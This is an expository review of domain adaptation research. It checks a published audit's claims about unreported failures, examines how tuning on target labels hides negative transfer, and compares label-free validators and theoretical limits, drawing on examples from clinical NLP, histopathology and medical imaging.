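In a single paragraph, Naik and colleagues write that "many studies from our sample do not analyze failures". By failures, they mean source-target pairs on which adaptation didn't improve performance. They add that papers presenting negative transfer are rare. They don't give a number for either claim, so "many" could mean 30 papers or 80. They did publish their coding of every paper, which would be a good starting point for a count.

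Their definition of failure is broader than negative transfer because it includes pairs on which adaptation made no difference. The finding is also about failures that papers left unexplained, not failures that went unreported, since the team could identify a failure only if the paper included the result.

Naik and colleagues list five example studies that tested their methods on both specialist text, such as medical records, and informal text, such as tweets. Three have positive results throughout. In the list, one of the other two shows "positive transfer" on 4 of 5 web domains and 10 of 11 historical periods, and the other shows it on 4 of 6 and 5 of 9 medical settings. Naik and colleagues say that studies like these don't investigate the remaining cases, but the original papers only partly support this.

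### Two of the examples, checked against the original papers

The medical figures come from *Adaptive Multi-Task Transfer Learning for Chinese Word Segmentation in Medical Text* (Xing, Zhu and Zhang, 2018). Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to decide where each word ends. General-purpose tools do this badly on medical text. For example, one popular tool reads the first two characters of a blood disorder's name as "high-speed train".

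Xing and colleagues tested 15 source-target pairs, using all the source training data and a tenth of the target's. Their method trains on both domains at once and penalises differences between the two domains' features. All nine versions they tried beat the target-only model on every pair, so there was no negative transfer against that baseline.

The "failures" are dataset pairs on which the new method did worse than another transfer method, which simply trained a model on the source and then fine-tuned it on the target. The best version of the new method outperformed all the other methods on four of the six pairs of medical datasets. It also did so on four of the nine pairs with general text as the source, although Naik and colleagues incorrectly report five.

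Xing and colleagues also discuss why their method sometimes lost. For the nine general-to-medical pairs, they counted how many of the 500 most common two-token sequences in each dataset were shared by the source and target. Their method won on the four pairs that shared 23 to 27 sequences and lost on the five that shared 50 to 135. Between medical datasets, it lost only when moving between cardiology and respiratory records, which were much more alike than either was to posts from a medical forum. Their explanation is that fine-tuning has a good starting point when the domains are similar and finishes by training on target data alone, whereas their method keeps fitting the source as well.

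Xing and colleagues investigated the losses but didn't test this explanation. The forum was the target in three of the five general-to-medical losses, so the forum itself may have been the difficulty. The paper's abstract is misleading, however. In it, they claim "consistently higher accuracy" than the other transfer methods, but fine-tuning did better on seven of the 15 pairs, by up to five points.

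The web and historical figures come from *Unsupervised Multi-Domain Adaptation with Feature Embeddings* (Yang and Eisenstein, 2015), a study of adapting part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. The method beat the unadapted tagger on all five web domains and in all 11 historical tests. It "failed" on one web domain, reviews, where it scored 92.15% and a rival adaptation method scored 92.25%. Yang and Eisenstein mention this in the text and note that the rival uses more basic features. In the one historical "failure", the full method scored 0.03 points below a simpler version of itself.

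In both papers, Naik and colleagues counted a result as a failure when the method wasn't the best one tested, so reading "4 of 6" and "5 of 9" as success rates against no transfer would be badly misleading. The general claim may still be true of the rest of the sample, but these examples support it only weakly.

In their audit, Naik and colleagues found 23 studies that combined several adaptation methods without analysing when combining them works. They separately describe a 2014 paper in which Jochim and Schütze found, in early experiments, that two methods together did worse than either alone at judging whether a citation was favourable. Jochim and Schütze reported the result but didn't look for a combination that might have worked.

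### Strong and mixed results

Naik and colleagues classified the results for each combination of method and task that had enough studies. They called a result "strong positive" if the method beat every other method in every setting tested, and "mixed" if it wasn't the best in some settings. They left out studies that used the method only as a baseline for a newer one.

| Method family | Task or type of text | Baseline only | Strong positive | Mixed |
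|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature augmentation | Text classification | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Feature augmentation | Finding names and events | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Feature augmentation | Specialist text | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Loss augmentation | Text classification | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Loss augmentation | Informal text | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Pretraining | Text classification | 4 | 8 | 1 |

Feature augmentation uses features shared by the domains to link the remaining features. Loss augmentation adds terms to the training loss, as DANN does. Naik and colleagues call loss augmentation and pretraining "extremely promising" based on these counts.

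The counts don't measure negative transfer, since a "mixed" method may have beaten the source-only model everywhere. They also depend on results reported by the researchers who were promoting each method. Excluding studies that used a method only as a baseline removes the cases in which another team ran it, although those teams had their own reason to want it to lose. The eight strong results out of nine for pretraining may therefore reflect what researchers publish as much as how well pretraining works.

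### Where there is little published evidence

Naik and colleagues also drew two "evidence gap maps", grids that show how many studies tested each family of methods on each kind of task or text. Both are sparse. Only four studies tried adding parameters to a model or freezing some of its own, and all four had positive results. Most of the work on active learning, in which a person labels the target examples that would teach the model most, dealt with sentiment in text.

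Ten of the 100 papers were surveys or similar work. Among the other 90, ten studied clinical text, nine biomedical text and three financial text, and one studied security and defence reports. Fewer than a tenth attempted tasks with complex outputs, such as working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Most studies used only English, and most assumed that labelled target data was available.

An empty cell doesn't show whether anyone ran the experiment. The maps also count studies rather than source-target pairs, so even a well-filled cell may contain many untested pairs.

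### A test on clinical records

The team then ran an experiment of its own in one of these neglected areas. They trained a BERT language model on labelled news text and adapted it to clinical records without using any clinical labels. One task was to find entities, either simply marking them ("any type") or also naming their type. The other was to find events. The scores are F1:

| Target data | Source-only | DANN | Self-training | Further pretraining | Instance weighting |
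|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, any type, i2b2 2006 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Entities, any type, i2b2 2010 | 15.7 | 21.7 | 8.3 | 19.1 | 17.9 |
| Entities, any type, i2b2 2014 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
| Entities with type, i2b2 2006 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| Entities with type, i2b2 2014 | 25.9 | 24.2 | 27.7 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| Events, i2b2 2012 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 18.2 | 16.6 | 26.6 |
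| Events, MTSamples | 63.0 | 70.3 | 55.1 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| Results below source-only | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Of the 28 adapted results, 11 are below the source-only model. Further pretraining, which looked strong in the published papers, was never the best method and scored below the source-only model in four of seven cases. The papers in the tally were about text classification, so this doesn't directly contradict them. The tables don't show variation between runs, and some of the shortfalls are small.

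Naik and colleagues mainly discuss which method performed best in each setting. They suggest that further pretraining caused some forgetting, and that self-training did badly on i2b2 2010 because it spread the original model's mistakes. Although they criticise other papers for passing over failures, they don't mention that 11 of their own results fell below the source-only model, or discuss DANN's two losses.

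A higher F1 score can also hide a drop in recall, the share of entities that a model finds. The entities in i2b2 2014 are private details such as names and dates. Self-training raised the F1 score for finding them from 25.7 to 31.5 because it produced fewer false alarms, but recall fell from 32.8% to 23.6%. A hospital that wanted to remove these details before sharing its records would have been better off with the unadapted model, though neither model is nearly good enough for the job.

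### A negative result with an explanation

Naik and colleagues cite Plank, Johannsen and Søgaard (2014) as one of the rare papers that present negative transfer. *Importance weighting and unsupervised domain adaptation of POS taggers*, subtitled "a negative result", strictly speaking reports no significant gain rather than a measured loss, but it is still a good example of how to learn from a method that doesn't work.

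Plank and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger on *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested it on five kinds of web text: answers to questions, reviews, emails, weblogs and newsgroups. They had no labelled web text to train on, so they tried importance weighting, which gives more weight to source sentences that resemble the target. The ideal weight is the ratio of a sentence's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, as in Wang's discriminator gate but without labels. That ratio is unknown, so the team trained a classifier to tell news sentences from web sentences and used its estimated probability that a sentence came from the web as the weight. Training updates the tagger after each mistake, and the weight sets the size of the update.

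They tried classifiers based on the words themselves, on clusters of similar words, and on the parts of speech that Wiktionary lists for each word. They also tried rescaling the weights and grouping them into bands. None of these significantly improved accuracy on any of the five domains.

The classifiers might have produced poor weights, so the team also tried 500 random sets from each of three distributions. None gave a significant improvement, and most left accuracy about the same or slightly lower. This test is weaker than it looks, because independent random weights tend to cancel out over a training set of 731,000 words and so would rarely change the tagger much.

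The analysis of the errors is more convincing. Weighting can change how strongly the tagger links a word to a tag, or one tag to the next. Suppose the source has three two-word sentences, all starting with tag A, and the second word has tag B in two of them. The tagger learns that B follows A two-thirds of the time. Halving the weight of those two sentences lowers the figure to one half. But news and web text already had very similar tag sequences, and most words had only one possible tag, so weighting had little to correct.

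The big difference was in vocabulary. About 11.5% of the words in the news test set had not appeared in training, compared with 22% to 30% in the web text. The tagger cannot learn these words from reweighted source sentences, because none of those sentences contain them.

The team then checked this diagnosis by trying a remedy that helps only with unseen words. They restricted the tagger to the parts of speech that Wiktionary allows for each word. Accuracy rose significantly on all five domains, by between 0.4 and 1.4 points:

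| | Answers | Reviews | Emails | Weblogs | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 93.41 | 94.44 | 93.54 | 94.81 | 94.55 |
| With Wiktionary's tags | 94.09 | 94.85 | 94.31 | 95.99 | 95.97 |

Plank and colleagues conclude that importance weighting "cannot help" in this setting, which is a strong claim to base on one source and five kinds of English web text. But they also identified vocabulary as the main problem, a diagnosis other researchers could use. A year later, Yang and Eisenstein worked on the same five web domains with a method that learns from unlabelled target text, including the beginnings and endings of words. In their example, it placed the rare word "toughness" close to "tightness" and "thickness". The method beat their unadapted tagger by 1.8 points on average, which fits that diagnosis.

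Plank and colleagues also note that, because of publication bias, they couldn't tell how many others had already tried importance weighting on language tasks.

### Newer papers that examine a loss

Some later papers investigate negative transfer, though often in a competing method. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation with Mixture of Experts* (2018) found that adding Twitter as a source made an ordinary tagger trained on the combined sources worse. As the researchers added more Twitter data, that tagger kept getting worse on two of the target domains, while their own method kept improving. The analysis is useful, but it also helps promote the new method.

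*Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction* examines a failure in the researchers' own experiments. They were trying to predict which protein fragments trigger an immune response, and adversarial adaptation between sources of fragments didn't help. They suspected that fragments from different sources were too dissimilar, and tested this by comparing a model trained on all the sources with separate models for each one.

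*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) tested coding agents that can draw on memories of tasks from other domains. The researchers collected tasks that an agent solved without the memories but failed with them, and sorted the causes into three groups. Some memories looked relevant but led the agent to wrong assumptions, some made it too confident in superficial checks, and some led it to reuse a successful approach where it didn't fit. Agents don't always give the same answer twice, so some of these failures may be due to chance.

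Sharma and Sharma tested adaptation on databases of mass shootings and report each method's worst result across the databases as well as its average. In its worst result, DANN's best configuration found 47% of the most severe incidents, while every other method's worst result was zero. They suggest that DANN works better when the target's records are incomplete, but say only that the results are consistent with this.

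A loss can still be easy to miss in a recent paper. In *Directed evolution algorithm drives neural prediction* (2025), a classifier trained on data from English speakers in Chicago scored 50.95% on English speakers in Melbourne, about what guessing would achieve. After a standard adaptation method, it scored 43.81%. The two figures are in separate tables, and the paper's verdict is that feature alignment was "insufficient to overcome the evaluated shifts". A reader has to compare the tables to see that accuracy had fallen by seven points. (On the other two targets it rose, but with very wide margins of error.)

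### Audits in other fields

The closest equivalent in computer vision is Musgrave, Belongie and Lim's survey of 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. It records the best method's lead over the baselines and how each paper chose its settings, but not whether the papers explained cases where their methods did worse.

Many of the losses in vision papers' results tables may be due to chance. *Key Design Choices in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) notes that papers in this area usually report a single run. When the researchers ran each method with five seeds, the differences between methods were often smaller than the variation between runs.

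Some medical imaging studies re-test adaptation techniques. *A Systematic Comparison of Task Adaptation Techniques for Digital Histopathology*, for example, compared eight techniques and linked negative transfer to how much the domains differ. But there seems to be no audit of how published papers in medical imaging or time series treat their failures, and none that covers adaptation papers from 2025 or 2026. Naik and colleagues' sample ends in December 2020, before most of the work on test-time adaptation and medical language models.

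The only count of negative conclusions covers computational research more broadly. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* surveyed 43 papers that introduced new methods, and none reached a negative conclusion.

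## How tuning on target labels hides failures, and what happens without them

Every adaptation method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the weight on feature matching and when to stop training. In ordinary machine learning, engineers try several settings and keep the one that scores best on held-out labelled data. In unsupervised adaptation they have no labelled target data for this, and held-out source data measures accuracy in the wrong domain. Research benchmarks do come with target labels, however, and most researchers use them to choose settings.

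Suppose three settings of a method score 75%, 71% and 62% on the target, and the source-only model scores 70%. Oracle validation selects the first setting, and the paper accurately reports a gain of 5 points but leaves out the 62%. A hospital that picks a setting at random will score 69.3% on average, 0.7 points below the source-only model, and has a one-in-three chance of losing 8 points.

Oracle validation reveals negative transfer only if every setting does worse than the source-only model, so the more settings a team tries, the fewer losses it will report. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) trained six methods on 21 source-target pairs of images, with ten random settings each, and saved 20 checkpoints (copies of the model) during every run. The share of checkpoints that beat the source-only model was 14.6% for MCD, 24.9% for DANN and 48.4%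 for BNM, a method that rewards confident and varied predictions. The other three methods fell between MCD and BNM, so with all six, a randomly chosen checkpoint would fail to beat the source-only model more often than not. If ten independent attempts each had MCD's 14.6% chance of beating it, there would be a 79% chance that at least one did, and oracle validation would then select a successful attempt.

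When a team chooses a setting and measures its accuracy on the same images, luck also inflates the score. If ten settings all had a true accuracy of 70%, and the team tested each on a different set of 500 images, the best score would be about 73% on average. In practice the settings share one set of images, which makes this inflation smaller.

### An audit of 49 papers

Musgrave and colleagues surveyed 49 papers and compared each paper's stated method for choosing settings with what its code did. Official code was available for 35. In 30 of these, the code used full oracle validation. Two used labels for part of the target data, and one combined target labels with another measure. Only two used no target labels, relying on source accuracy or the model's confidence.

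Only 11 of the 35 papers describe how they chose their settings, and the code matches the description in two of them. Six papers name one of three label-free validators (reverse validation, importance-weighted validation or DEV), but the code uses the oracle in five of them and confidence in the sixth. Released code may differ from the code that produced a paper's tables, so the audit doesn't prove that the descriptions are false, but a reader couldn't reproduce the results as described.

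Some papers use the same settings for every source-target pair. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019), You, Wang and colleagues suspect that researchers find these settings with the target labels of one pair and then reuse them on the others. A hospital with only one pair has no other pair to take settings from.

One reasonable defence of oracle validation, noted in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), is that its results can be read as an upper limit on what a method could achieve. That limit is useful to know, provided the paper says that is what it is reporting. The practice has continued. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own models without labels in one set of experiments, and notes that all the methods in the comparison report their best accuracy according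 to the target labels.

### How validators estimate accuracy without labels

A validator scores each checkpoint without using target labels, and the user keeps the checkpoint with the best score. The main validators rely on different assumptions, and each can rank a bad model above a better one when its assumption fails.

Reverse validation trains a second model in the opposite direction:

1. Adapt a model from source to target with the setting under test.
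2. Use it to give every target image a pseudo-label.
3. Adapt a new model from the pseudo-labelled target images to the source images, ignoring the real source labels.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the source, where the real labels are available.

Reverse validation relies on bad pseudo-labels producing a bad reverse model, but two opposite mistakes can cancel out. If feature matching pairs source tumours with normal target patches, the first model labels every target patch wrongly. If the second model matches the domains in the same way, it reverses the mistake and scores 100% on the source. Reverse validation also doubles the training time. Neither of Musgrave's benchmarks tested it, so they don't measure how much accuracy it loses.

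Importance-weighted validation estimates target error from labelled source images, using the kind of weights that Plank and colleagues tried in training. Each weight $w$ is an input's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. In the first section's staining example, the source had 90% pale patches and 10% dark ones, and the target had 20% and 80%. The weights are therefore 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 for pale patches and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for dark ones. The classifier was wrong on 2% of pale patches and 30% of dark ones, so the weighted error is

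$$0.9 \times 0.22 \times 2\% \;+\; 0.1 \times 8 \times 30\% \;\approx\; 24.4\%$$

This matches the true target accuracy of 75.6%. However, the dark patches make up a tenth of the validation set but carry four-fifths of the total weight, so a few unusual ones can change the estimate a lot. The method fails if the target contains a stain that never appears in the source, because no source patch can represent it. It also assumes covariate shift.

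Deep embedded validation (DEV), the method that You and colleagues propose, tries to make the weights less extreme by calculating them from the adapted model's features, which should differ less between domains than the images do. As in Wang's discriminator gate, the weights come from a classifier that guesses the domain, but DEV's classifier needs no target labels. DEV then corrects for an unlucky sample. The true average weight is 1, so if the sample's average is higher, the weighted error is probably off too. With $\ell$ for the loss on each image and bars for averages, the score is

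$$\text{DEV} = \overline{w\ell} + \eta\,(\overline{w} - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,\,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}$$

If the average weighted loss is 0.30, the average weight is 1.1 and $\eta$ is −0.5, the corrected estimate is 0.25. When the weights hardly vary, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so the score can become enormous.

DEV has a more basic weakness: it assumes the same features go with the same labels in both domains. If matching has paired up the wrong classes, the two sets of features look identical, every weight is about 1, and DEV returns the low source error even for a model that gets every target image wrong.

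Entropy-based validators ignore the source labels and prefer confident predictions on the target. A model that confidently calls every patch "tumour" therefore gets a perfect score. Information maximisation guards against this by also rewarding variety. If $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities for target image $i$, and $H$ is entropy, the score is

$$\text{IM} = H(\overline{p}) - \overline{H(p_i)}$$

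The all-tumour model now scores 0, while a model that confidently labels half the patches as tumour scores 0.69. But the score favours equal class frequencies even when the true frequencies are unequal. If 90% of the target patches contain tumour, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores only 0.33. The validator would rank the even split higher, although it mislabels at least 40% of the patches.

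*Tune it the Right Way* (2021) introduced soft neighbourhood density (SND), which checks whether the target images form tight groups. It turns the similarities between each image's features and those of every other image into probabilities, then averages the entropy of those probabilities across images. A high score means that images have many close neighbours. With 1,000 images in two tight groups of 500, the score is about 6.2 (ln 499). If the network collapses all 1,000 into one group, the score rises to about 6.9 (ln 999), although the features no longer separate the classes.

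### How much accuracy the validators lose

Kaichao You and colleagues tested DEV with four adaptation methods on standard image benchmarks. The models it selected were 0.1 to 0.4 points below the oracle's on average. Importance-weighted validation lost 4.5 points on Office-31 and 17.8 on VisDA, where the source images are computer-generated and the target images are real photographs.

DEV did much worse when Musgrave and colleagues tested it. They ran a search on 11 source-target pairs and compared each validator's choice with the oracle's. The table shows the average points lost when users rely on the validator only for the settings and checkpoint of an adaptation method they have already picked, and when they also rely on it to choose the method.

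| Validator | Method already chosen | Method chosen by the validator |
|---|---|---|
| Information maximisation | 7.0 | 13.9 |
| DEV | 9.0 | 14.8 |
| SND | 20.9 | 79.0 |

These figures benefit from a filter that the team set using target labels. Before selection, it discarded any model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's. Without the filter, DEV selected a model no better than guessing on every pair. SND did so even with the filter when it had to choose the method.

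In the last column, the models selected by information maximisation and DEV averaged 68.7% and 67.5%. The source-only model averaged 71.5% on the same pairs, though on different images from the same domains. A user who relied on either validator to choose everything would probably have done better on average without adapting.

The size of the search may explain why DEV's results are so different in the two papers. You et al. tried a few learning rates and a few values of one or two other settings, most of them close to the defaults. Musgrave et al. used random searches over wide ranges, which also produced some very bad models. An unreliable score is more likely to select a bad model when there are more of them.

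### A million checkpoints

In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) saved a million checkpoints from ten adaptation methods and scored them with 35 versions of eight validators. They then paired each method with the validator that ranked its checkpoints best.

Across the 19 pairs in MNIST→MNIST-M, Office-31 and Office-Home, the ten methods give 190 results. With the oracle, none falls below the source-only model. With the label-free validators, 66 fall below it, 40 equal it, and 84 beat it. Some of the losses are large. On W→A, the method BSP scored 43.8%, compared with 71.5% for the source-only model.

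The oracle's zero is less impressive than it looks because the candidates seem to have included the unadapted model, which the oracle could always choose. A real user might also get a figure higher than 66, because the team chose a validator for each method using target labels, which a real user wouldn't have.

For six of the ten methods, including DANN, the best validator was accuracy on held-out source images. This validator tends to favour the unadapted model, since adaptation usually lowers source accuracy. On DomainNet, DANN averaged 57.2% over twelve pairs with the oracle. With source accuracy as the validator, it averaged almost exactly the same as the source-only model, 50.3%, because the validator kept selecting the model from before adaptation. This avoids negative transfer but gives up a gain of about seven points.

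The best combination, MCC with ClassAMI, was much more successful. ClassAMI is a new validator that clusters images by their features and checks whether the clusters agree with the model's predictions. On the Office and DomainNet pairs, this combination scored an average of 2.3 points below the oracle and never fell below the source-only model. It did worse than the source-only model only on MNIST→MNIST-M, where it scored 49.9% against 57.6%. Label-free selection can therefore work well with a good combination, but a user with a new kind of data doesn't know which combination is good.

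### When the safe model is among the candidates

Ericsson and colleagues tested 15 label-free validators, including many that earlier benchmarks had left out. With the oracle, which uses target labels, all six adaptation methods beat the source-only model's average of 63.5%, by 4 to 9 points. With the label-free validators, 56 of the 90 combinations of method and validator averaged less than 63.5%. Some of the validators were borrowed from clustering research and were unlikely to work well, but four of the six methods also averaged less than the source-only model when the validator was entropy, a common choice.

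The best validators compared predictions with clusters, as ClassAMI does. One of them, V-measure, was 3.6 points below the oracle on average, compared with 4.3 for source accuracy, 7.7 for entropy and 35.3 for SND. The better validators also did best on target images that the method had not adapted to. Earlier studies often scored models on the images used for adaptation, which can hide overfitting.

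Source-free and test-time adaptation were riskier. Ericsson and colleagues included the unadapted model among the candidates, so a good validator could have avoided any loss by selecting it. In source-free adaptation on Office-Home, 17 of the 36 combinations averaged lower accuracy than the source-only model. The clustering score ARI was one of the better validators in the ordinary setting, but with one source-free method it selected models that averaged 1.6% accuracy. Random guessing among the 65 categories would score about the same. The models selected by V-measure beat the source-only model with all three methods.

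Results for test-time adaptation depended on the dataset. On small photographs with artificial damage, Tent beat the unadapted model with all 12 validators. On Office-Home, every combination of Tent or SHOT with a validator scored below the unadapted model's 57.0%. The oracle's best result was 60.2%, so even perfect selection would have gained little.

### Medical images

In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) tested ten adaptation methods and 13 validators on brain scans, chest X-rays and images of the retina. They included source-only models, which the group's earlier study of how to choose among methods did not.

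Averaged over 11 source-target pairs, the oracle's choice from all the methods had a balanced accuracy of 84.5%. The best validator's choice averaged 78.2%, even though the researchers picked the best validator for each pair in hindsight. The gap also appeared with three other network designs, including a vision transformer, on the one pair where the researchers tried them, so it isn't limited to older networks.

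The same validator could be helpful with one method and misleading with another. When Xiong and colleagues adapted models from one kind of retinal image to another, a validator based on BNM ranked one method's checkpoints well (correlation of 0.88 with true accuracy) but tended to rank another's in reverse (−0.42). Comparing checkpoints from different methods was harder, and most validators' scores had weak or negative correlations with accuracy.

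Users must also choose settings and a checkpoint for the source-only model, so the baseline is uncertain. On one pair of Alzheimer's datasets, the best source-only model, which the oracle selected using target labels, scored 88.2%. DEVN, a more stable version of DEV, selected a source-only model that scored 80.9%. When DEVN could choose from all methods, its selection scored 85.7%. This score is 4.8 points above the source-only model chosen without labels, but 2.5 points below the best one. The first comparison is closer to a hospital's real choice. Scores varied by several points between the five splits of the data, so neither difference is certain.

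### Warnings before, during and after adaptation

A validator only ranks candidate models, but a hospital also needs to know whether to adapt its model at all. Some researchers have looked for a warning sign in the unlabelled data.

Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, calculate a score before any adaptation takes place. A pretrained network turns the images into features, and the program finds the centre of each source class. For each target image, it measures the distance $d_1$ to the nearest centre and $d_2$ to the second nearest. The score is the average over all target images of

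$$\frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_2}$$

An image at distances 0.2 and 0.5 from its two closest classes contributes 0.6, while one at 0.4 and 0.5 contributes 0.2 because it is almost as close to the second class as to the first. A high average suggests that the network can already match each target image to the source class it resembles.

Across four benchmarks and several networks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy after adaptation. That figure is high partly because some benchmarks are harder than others; within each benchmark, the correlations were lower, from 0.56 to 0.81. For a single target, where a user would be choosing among sources and networks, they ranged from 0.35 to 0.83.

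PAS can be wrong when the class nearest an image isn't the right one. In one benchmark, many photographs contain several objects, so an image could be very close to the class of an object other than the labelled one. On DomainNet, with a ResNet-101, sketches were the best of three sources for classifying clip art, but PAS ranked them last.

PAS also doesn't predict negative transfer directly. Diniz and colleagues compare it with accuracy after adaptation, not with the gain over a source-only model. A pair could score high because the unadapted network already does well, and adaptation might still lower the network's accuracy. Diniz and colleagues took most of the accuracies from published papers and a public code library, so many of them probably also depend on oracle validation.

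A second approach is to watch for trouble during training. *Reducing Negative Transfer in Domain Adaptation for Vibration Fault Diagnosis* (2026) adds a monitoring rule to methods that detect damaged bearings from a machine's vibrations. The rule tracks the entropy of the target predictions and the trend in the feature-matching loss. If adaptation looks unstable, the program pauses training and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

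The researchers tested the rule on two collections of bearing recordings, using MMD and CORAL for adaptation. Negative transfer relative to the source-only model occurred repeatedly, especially on the harder shifts in one collection. The rule reduced the harm in some cases from the other collection but didn't consistently prevent it. This is expected, because the signals it uses, entropy and matching loss, can both fall smoothly and make training look healthy even when a model matches the wrong classes or becomes confidently wrong.

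Other methods estimate the finished model's target error by comparing its predictions with another model's. Suppose two models disagree on 30% of target images and the second is wrong on 10%. The first must be wrong on between 20% and 40%. But without labels, the second model's error rate is also unknown, and two models that make the same mistakes will agree even when they are wrong.

Proxy risk, which Musgrave and colleagues describe in their 2022 paper, tests a model by training a second "check" model to contradict its target predictions as much as possible while keeping a low DANN loss. If the check model succeeds, very different predictions also fit the data, and the first model is probably inaccurate. The method needs a new check model for every checkpoint, which took too much computation for their benchmark. It also treats a low DANN loss as a sign of a good model, but that loss can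 be low even when source classes are matched to the wrong target classes.

In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li and colleagues estimate a model's error rate using CLIP as an outside reference. They combine CLIP's predictions with the model's, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and count how often the model disagrees with the combined prediction. Across 18 test sets, the estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next-best method.

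An error of that size makes it hard to detect most of the losses in earlier sections. If the estimates are 70% for the source-only model and 74% for the adapted one, the source-only model could easily be the more accurate of the two. The comparison might be more reliable if both estimates are wrong in the same direction. However, Li and colleagues tested models trained only on source data, and adaptation methods that raise confidence could distort an estimate based on it.

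### Why no check works for every shift

Better validators can't remove the problem completely. Suppose a source-only and an adapted tumour classifier disagree on 200 of 1,000 target patches. Each patch is either tumour or normal, so exactly one classifier is right on each of those 200. The adapted classifier might be right on all of them at one hospital, where adaptation would gain 20 percentage points of accuracy, and wrong on all of them at another hospital with identical images, where it would lose 20. A check that uses only the source data, the unlabelled images and the two models gives the same answer at both hospitals, so it must be wrong at one of them.

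An assumption about the shift could rule out one of the hospitals, but common assumptions may not be enough. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three:

- The source and target inputs have similar distributions.
- Some single classifier has a low error in both domains.
- The shift is a covariate shift, so any given input has the same label probabilities in both domains.

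They proved that covariate shift together with only one of the other two assumptions doesn't guarantee success for any algorithm without target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that, with either pairing, the error on some tasks exceeds one half with a probability of more than one half.

The covariate shift assumption does not constrain the labels of inputs that occur in only one domain. If the 200 disputed patches have a stain that the source hospital never used, both versions of the target hospital satisfy the assumption. Ben-David and colleagues also showed that reweighting source examples to resemble the target can greatly improve the result on one task and greatly worsen it on another, even though the two tasks look the same without target labels.

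These theorems concern worst-case guarantees. They don't show that worst cases are common, and a check can still be right most of the time on the shifts hospitals encounter. Unlabelled data can also be valuable under the right assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which unlabelled target examples can replace most of the labelled source examples a learner would otherwise need. But even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

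*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes another response, "testable learning", in which the learner must either produce a model with low target error or reject the target data. A hospital could treat a rejection as a reason to get labels. The guarantee of low error still needs some assumption about how labels relate to images, because the unlabelled images are the same at both hospitals in the example above.

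### What a few target labels buy

Xiong and colleagues tested how much a few labels would help. They labelled part of the target validation data and selected the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on that part. They used 5 to 25 labelled scans for the brain data and 1% to 5% of the set for the other images. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent. The best validator is again the one chosen in hindsight for each pair.

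| Pair | Fewest labels | Most labels | Best validator | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult→child chest X-rays | 76.5 | 85.0 | 79.1 | 89.7 |
| Brain scans, ADNI-1→ADNI-3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 94.2 |
| Average of all 11 pairs | 74.8 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 84.5 |

The largest labelling budget did better than the best validator on average, but the smallest did worse. With five labelled scans, many of the roughly 1,500 candidates will have the same score, so the choice among them is mostly luck. Even one per cent of a large X-ray collection can mean more than 260 images to label.

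Averaging the predictions of the models chosen by all the validators needs no labels and scored 78.0%, almost as high as the best validator. But on one pair of X-ray collections it scored 55.1%, against 74.9% for the best validator's choice, because some of the averaged models were very poor.

Musgrave and colleagues object that anyone who has target labels should train on them, and You and colleagues make a similar point. But *Tune it the Right Way* suggests that tuning on a small labelled set may be reasonable for methods that are hard to tune without one. Training on 50 labelled patches might improve a tumour classifier a little, but keeping them for testing could show that adaptation has made it much worse.

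Comparing two finished models takes far fewer labels than choosing among 1,500. In the example with 1,000 patches, a pathologist needs to consider only the 200 on which the classifiers disagree, since the other 800 can't affect the comparison. Suppose the pathologist labels 50 of these at random and the adapted classifier is right on 12. It is then probably right on about a quarter of the 200, which would mean that adaptation lowered accuracy by roughly 10 points over all 1,000 patches, with a margin of error of about 5 points. To confirm a loss of 2 points, the pathologist might have to label nearly all 200.

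## Why negative results go unwritten and unpublished

Suppose a research team tests an adaptation method on twelve source-target pairs and finds that it does worse than the source-only model on four. Other researchers will learn of these failures only if the team keeps the four pairs in the study, writes the study up, finds room in the paper for the results and gets the paper through peer review.

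### From experiment to print

The choice of source-target pairs can keep losses out of a paper before anyone starts writing it. In the re-test by Musgrave and colleagues, MCD lost to the source-only model on two of the six Office-31 pairs. A paper that left out those two would show no losses, and MCD's average gain would rise from 3.0 points to 5.9. Readers could not tell from the table whether the team had picked the other four pairs in advance and never tested these two, or had run all six and left two results unpublished after seeing the scores.

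*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* describes a "surprising lack of guidance" on how to design and report studies of new computational methods, in contrast to decades of discussion about study design in health research.

The team then decides whether to write a paper. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists several reasons not to: journals may reject the paper, writing it takes time from other work, few people will cite it, and funders may prefer positive results. According to *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026), students hesitate to report failures when they believe a paper needs a record score to be accepted.

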